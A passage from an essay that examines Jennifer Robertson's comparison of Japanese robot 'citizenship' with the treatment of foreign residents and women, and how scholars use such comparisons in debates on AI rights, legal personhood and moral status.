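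Reviewers mostly welcomed the book's debunking. Its publisher, the University of California Press, which naturally selects favourable quotes, cites the journal *Japanese Studies* calling Robertson's "dismantling of the myths and propaganda" about Japanese robots incredibly valuable. Her approach, which she describes as "eclectic, genre-crossing", makes the generalisations that Shibe and Tebble criticised hard to check. She moves between policy papers, cartoons, interviews and fieldwork without always saying how strong each is as evidence.

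One of these generalisations concerns the idea that robots are in some sense alive. In an interview with Robertson for CaMP Anthropology, the anthropologist Daniel White picked out her discussion of Makoto Nishimura, a biologist who built a mechanical figure called Gakutensoku in 1928. Robertson cites him as an example of a long-standing view among Japanese scientists that robots and humans belong to one "network of animate entities".

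In *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (2021), White and Hirofumi Katsuno look at how people act on such ideas. They describe a Buddhist memorial service for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and treat amusement as a large part of it. People can grieve for a robot dog and enjoy the oddness of doing so. If that is the usual attitude, we can infer little from a priest chanting for an Aibo about whether its owner thinks people owe it anything. Towns that issue residence certificates to cartoon characters seem to be similarly playful.

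More recent government policy has less to do with the family. Under the label "Robot Friendly", the economy ministry promotes changes to buildings and working practices so that ordinary robots can operate in them, such as common standards that let robots from different makers call a lift. Robertson described robots that were expected to fit into a household and take on its roles, whereas these robots are equipment for delivering parcels or cleaning corridors. Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, a Stanford thesis, likewise studies coexistence with robots through robotics communities, institutions and public initiatives. The change matters for Robertson's argument because, in her account, robots would gain civil status through the household, and a cleaning robot in an office block doesn't belong to one.

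### Foreign residents, women and the register

Japan has taken some steps on human rights since 2014. A 2016 law condemned hate speech against people of foreign origin living legally in Japan, but set no penalties. The city of Kawasaki, which has a large Korean community, added fines in a 2019 ordinance. Parliament recognised the Ainu of northern Japan as an indigenous people the same year. Japan still had no general ban on racial discrimination, and Koudela called it the only developed country without a direct law against discrimination.

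The welfare ruling that Robertson cited still holds. In August 2024 the Tokyo High Court followed the same reasoning when it rejected the claim of a Ghanaian man who had kidney disease and could no longer work. Two months earlier, parliament had passed a law allowing the government to revoke permanent residence from people who deliberately fail to pay taxes or social insurance. The law does not apply to the special permanent status that most Zainichi Koreans without Japanese nationality hold. Other long-settled foreigners, however, can lose their right to stay for conduct that would bring a citizen only a bill or a penalty.

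For women, the clearest test of the forecast is the surname law, because it is tied to the same family register. Married couples must share one surname, and about 95 percent use the husband's. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2015 and again in 2021. In October 2024 the United Nations committee on discrimination against women asked Japan for the fourth time to change it. In 2025 opposition parties introduced bills to let couples keep separate names. A parliamentary committee debated them that June, the first such debate in 28 years, but did not vote on them.

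Sanae Takaichi, who presented Innovation 25 to the public as a minister in 2007, became prime minister in October 2025. She has long opposed separate surnames for married couples and prefers to give legal backing to the use of a maiden name at work, while keeping one surname per family in the family register (koseki). The one-surname rule does not apply to a Japanese woman who marries a foreigner. She can keep her own surname without any special procedure because her husband does not get an entry in the register.

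## How the comparison is used in debates on rights for AI

Academic writing on rights for AI has grown quickly since 2014, but Robertson's comparison between robots and foreign residents has had little influence on it. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), Harris and Anthis review 294 works on whether robots and other AI systems deserve moral concern. They cite Robertson on science fiction, the vagueness of the word "robot" and Paro, but not on the rights of ethnic minorities or foreigners.

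Their use of Paro shows how a doubtful claim gains authority. They write that the robot received its koseki (family register) in the city of Nanto, and list this among signs that policy-makers had begun to take robot rights seriously. If the document was a publicity item, as seems likely, it was not a policy. They also list the city of Tokyo as having granted residence to the chatbot Shibuya Mirai, when one ward had given it a souvenir certificate.

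Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, mentions the 2014 article twice, as an example of journal work on AI rights and of Western research on Asian religions and philosophies. Harris reports that the communications scholar David Gunkel cites it in connection with Asian thought in *Robot Rights* (2018), the first book devoted to the subject. Gellers (2021), in *Rights for Robots*, lists it in the references to a chapter on kinds of personhood. Gray instead cites Robertson's 2018 book, for its criticism of the idea that Japan is naturally "robot-loving".

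Others have made the comparison independently of Robertson. The futurist Sohail Inayatullah, who co-wrote a 1988 essay on the rights of robots, recalled that Pakistani colleagues had mocked him for worrying about robots when they themselves had no human or economic rights (quoted in Harris and Anthis). *Robot Rights?* (Birhane and van Dijk, 2020) argues at length for putting human welfare first and does not cite Robertson. Her contribution was to apply an old objection to Japan, its registers and its excluded residents.

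People who make this comparison may mean any of three things:

- Giving status to machines takes something away from people.
- People's claims should be settled before anyone considers those of machines.
- A society's treatment of robots shows whom it counts as its own.

Robertson's evidence gives little support to the claim that people lose out, some to the claim that people should come first, and the most to the claim about belonging.

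### Does status for robots cost people anything?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who wrote "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), sees moral status as a zero-sum game, according to Gellers. In her view, treating an AI system as responsible for its actions would make sense only if it gave people more control over the technology and the benefits outweighed the loss of human responsibility. She would prefer that nobody build machines with a claim to moral status.

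Gunkel disagrees, writing that debating robot rights "does not necessarily take anything away from human beings" (quoted by Devlin in *Robot Rights, by David J. Gunkel*). One reason is that these rights may be quite different from human rights, a distinction people often miss, according to The MIT Press Reader's *2020*. For example, a robot could have one legal protection without the right to vote.

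Some rights for robots would harm people more than others. A law against smashing delivery robots would do almost no harm to a foreign resident. Giving robots the vote would weaken everyone else's vote, since whoever controlled the software would control the robots' votes. Legal personhood could hurt accident victims. Harris quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who warned in 2017 that making robots legal persons would relieve the people who should control them of responsibility. Floridi preferred the Roman rule for slavery, under which the owner paid for damage a slave caused.

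Birhane and van Dijk took up this legal point in a 2024 paper with the law professor Frank Pasquale, "Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally". They argue that robot rights are best compared to corporate rights, which in their view have strengthened businesses and weakened workers, consumers and voters. This is the most convincing version of the claim that people lose out, because it is clear who would gain. A company that could assign its debts to its robot would have good reason to campaign for robot personhood.

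Robertson's Japanese evidence doesn't show a loss of this kind. The certificates gave robots no legal rights, and they did not stop foreigners from getting real residence records in 2012. Public money spent on robots might have gone to carers' wages instead, but that is a cost of industrial policy and would be the same if nobody had mentioned robot rights.

Giving robots status might do harm if sympathy for machines left people with less sympathy for one another. Harris and Anthis leave the link between attitudes to AI and attitudes to human outsiders as a question for future research. In the surveys they found, between 9.4 and 70 percent of respondents agreed that AI might deserve moral consideration in the future. The highest figure came from asking members of the World Transhumanist Association, who are not typical respondents, about robots that think and feel like humans and pose no threat.

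American research suggests that robots can even make people kinder to human outsiders. "Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?" (2020), by the psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray, reports six studies with 3,312 participants in total. Reminding people of the growing robot workforce reduced their prejudice against other groups and made them more willing to accept members of those groups as leaders or relatives. In a simulated economy, it also led them to divide wages more equally. The researchers' explanation is that differences between humans seem smaller when people compare themselves with robots.

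This is the reverse of what Robertson describes in Japan, where robots are accepted into the family while foreigners remain outsiders. Both can be true, because the American participants were thinking of robots as competitors for jobs, whereas the Inobe family's robot did the laundry. But the studies did not measure concern for robots, so they don't show whether people who care about AI care less about migrants.

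### Should people come first?

Birhane and van Dijk begin their case for human welfare by arguing that robots are tools, however human they look. They hold that a human being lives through a body, in a world shared with other people, and that tools, including robots, become part of this life, as a cane does for a blind person. They conclude that robots are not the kind of thing to which anyone could grant or deny rights. For the same reason, they reject Bryson's word "slave". They argue that enslaving people means treating them as machines, so a robot, which is already a machine, cannot be enslaved.

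They illustrate the point with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants thought they were giving electric shocks to a man who was really an actor. Some participants suffered afterwards because they believed they had killed him, but the actor was unharmed. Similarly, abusing a robot may make someone a worse person, and society may have reason to object, but the robot has suffered no injustice.

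The analogy with Milgram's experiment assumes the point in dispute. We know that Milgram's actor was unharmed because there were no shocks, but the two sides disagree about whether a future machine could be harmed.

Birhane and van Dijk also point to harm that AI already does to people, such as racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, vacuum cleaners that map the inside of homes, and low pay for workers who label AI training data. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, said that a delivery robot had trapped her on the road by blocking the ramp to the pavement. Birhane and van Dijk write that asking about the robot's right to be there is like protecting the gun instead of the victim.

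These are real harms, but robots had no rights in any of these cases. The delivery robot blocked the ramp because a company had put it on the street without making sure wheelchair users could get past. The remedy is to regulate the company, and someone who thinks a future AI might deserve moral concern can support that too.

Birhane and van Dijk also say that the debate on robot rights diverts attention from such problems, but they don't measure this effect. Harris and Anthis's literature search found 294 relevant works published since 1988, fewer than ten a year on average. The number was growing fast, but a field this small cannot have drawn much effort away from research on bias or surveillance.

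Their argument is weakest when it concerns the future. In 2020 they called the intelligent machine a fantasy, and AI has since become far more capable than they expected, although capability alone doesn't show that a machine feels anything. They add that even if they are wrong, their disbelief does less harm than other people's optimism, but this leaves out any harm to the machines. Harris and Anthis similarly criticize such dismissals in general for ignoring the long term, when there could be enormous numbers of sentient AI systems.

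If a machine could suffer, it would have a claim not to be tormented even if Japan had not yet reformed its nationality law. Countries enforce laws against cruelty to animals even though they haven't ended human poverty. Putting people first is a reasonable way to decide what to work on now, but a poor reason to deny that another being has any claim.

Robertson's evidence supports the practical version. In 2014 Zainichi Koreans had grievances that went back to 1952, and household robots had no interests to weigh against them. But this means the Koreans came first because only they had a claim. Comparing them with robots makes Japan's delay in addressing their grievances more embarrassing, but it doesn't strengthen the case for addressing them.

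### Sophia and the meaning of membership

Writers on robot rights more often cite Saudi Arabia as an example. In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, the kingdom announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanlike robot made by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. Harris searched the full texts of 270 works on the moral consideration of AI and found the name "Sophia" in 30 of them.

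The announcement drew much the same objection as Yokohama's certificate for a seal, which was that a nonhuman had been given a legal status denied to many people living in the country. Saudi women still needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad, and those married to foreigners could not automatically pass their nationality to their children. Sophia appeared on stage without a guardian or a headscarf. Millions of migrant workers had little prospect of citizenship. Gellers quotes critics who called the citizenship a "careful piece of marketing" and accused it of "eroding human rights".

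It is unclear what, if anything, Sophia's Saudi citizenship entitles the robot to. There is no sign that the grant took a right away from Saudi women, who gained the right to drive the following June. The government was advertising its ambitions in technology. Sophia had no home, family or job in the country, so the citizenship doesn't show that Saudis saw the robot as one of their own. Paro's family register and the Japanese certificates are better evidence of belonging, because they at least presented the robot as a relative or a neighbour.

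The Japanese AI researcher Arisa Ema also brought up human rights when discussing Sophia in Carnegie Council's *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema*, saying that many people do not have enough rights. The interview also covers the ethics code of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which says that AI must follow the same rules as the society's human members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". Researchers apparently included this article because they wanted to create AI that resembled human beings. Under the article, a machine can earn membership by behaving well. Many Zainichi Koreans have obeyed the law and paid taxes in Japan all their lives, but this has not made them citizens.

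Robertson's comparison works best here. Officials and engineers found it natural, or at least charming, to picture a robot as a member of the community, while the law kept long-settled residents out of the family register. But a ward's publicity office, a government illustrator and a robot's inventor do not represent Japanese society. The nationality law is much better evidence of who belongs, and it would exclude the same people even if Japan had no robots.

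### Relationships or the capacity to suffer

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and Gunkel have developed a theory that seems well suited to robots in the family. Harris explains that in 2010 Coeckelbergh proposed basing a robot's moral standing on how it appears to people within a particular relationship and the society around it, without requiring certain knowledge of what the robot is like inside. Gunkel reaches a similar view by drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, arguing that meeting another being places a demand on us before we have worked out what kind of being it is.

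The household that Robertson describes is a hard case for the theory that moral standing comes from relationships. Suppose the Inobe family talks to its robot every day and would grieve if it broke down, but has never spoken to the Filipino carer who lives across the road. Under this theory, the robot seems to have more moral standing than the carer, and a government could lower the standing of foreigners just by keeping them apart from everyone else.

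A follower of Levinas could answer that the stranger is precisely the person whose demand we must not ignore, so the family owes the carer something whether or not they have met. That is a good answer, but it means that some claims do not depend on existing relationships. Defenders of the theory then have to say which beings have such claims, a question the theory was meant to avoid.

Birhane and van Dijk also object to Coeckelbergh's statement that "we" emancipated slaves and women and made moral progress by doing so, which he made before going on to consider robots. To them, it sounds like a white Western man describing freedom as his gift, and they think that listing women, slaves and robots together demeans the humans. Gunkel uses the list because people have often used narrow ideas of who counts as human to exclude others. Robertson's account of Japan supports his historical point, but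 it also shows that people can welcome a machine while continuing to exclude other humans.

In *Should Robots Have Standing?* (2022), a collection edited by Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra adds the criticism that a theory in which robots matter because of how humans relate to them still puts humans at the centre.

The philosopher Johnny Søraker's more cautious relational theory, which Gellers describes, avoids the problem. It would give some moral status to an object that is irreplaceable to someone and part of that person's sense of who they are, but only on the lowest tier, below every being that can feel. The Inobe family's robot might then deserve some consideration for the family's sake, but it would still rank below the carer.

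Under theories based on sentience, the capacity for good and bad experiences, the case is easy because the carer can suffer and, as far as anyone can tell, a laundry robot cannot. Harris and Anthis found that sentience or consciousness was the criterion scholars used most often. They scored 192 of the works from 1, for firm opposition to moral consideration for AI, to 5, for firm support. The average was 3.8 overall and 2.6 among computer scientists and computer engineers. They point out that scholars who find the subject absurd may never write about it, so the true level of support is probably lower.

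The difficulty is recognising sentience and taking it seriously. Harris quotes the philosopher Peter Singer and his co-author Agata Sagan, who warned in 2009 that, judging by how people have treated animals, we cannot count on people to give sentient robots the moral standing they deserve.

Sentience also cannot settle Robertson's question, which was about citizenship. A tourist in Tokyo can suffer as much as any resident but has no claim to an entry in the koseki (family register). A relational standard suits citizenship much better than it suits moral status in general, because citizenship depends on ties to a country and its people. By that standard, a Korean whose family has lived in Osaka for three generations has a far stronger claim than a robot that left the factory last year. Robertson can make this point without a theory of robot minds.

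### A register without rights, and laws against personhood

Jones, the law professor who proposed a koseki for robots, is instead interested in what outsiders can learn from the register. A summary from the University of Miami School of Law contrasts his approach with Western family law, which is largely about the rights that family members can assert against one another. The koseki records facts about a family that may matter legally to other people, and public and private rules have long relied on those facts. An injured pedestrian could likewise use a register of robots to find out whom to sue.

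The proposal would register robots without making them members of anything. It also meets Floridi's objection, because makers, owners and users would remain responsible. It also shows that registration, citizenship and legal personhood are separate, since a Japanese company is a legal person but has no koseki, and a registered robot would have no rights.

Gellers notes that Western courts came to treat ships and corporations as legal persons because it was useful to the humans involved. The European Parliament had a similarly practical motive in 2017, when it suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", partly to deal with the damage they cause. Many AI researchers and roboticists signed an open letter against the idea. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead places duties on the companies and organisations that supply and use AI.

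The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Utah's law forbids public bodies to recognise AI, animals, plants or bodies of water as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further, declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying or owning property. Gellers also groups AI with nature, as Utah's law does, but to support extending rights beyond humans. He cites Ecuador's constitutional rights for nature and the legal rights of New Zealand's Whanganui River as signs that rights are no longer only for humans.

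Legislatures can decide who may own property, but not whether a machine is sentient. Research on AI moral status has meanwhile moved toward precautions that need no change in legal status. In "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024), the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious, or have interests of their own, in the near future, and urged companies to start assessing their systems for this. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic allowed some of its Claude models to end persistently abusive conversations, a precaution that inconveniences only a few abusive users if the models feel nothing. The company said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status.
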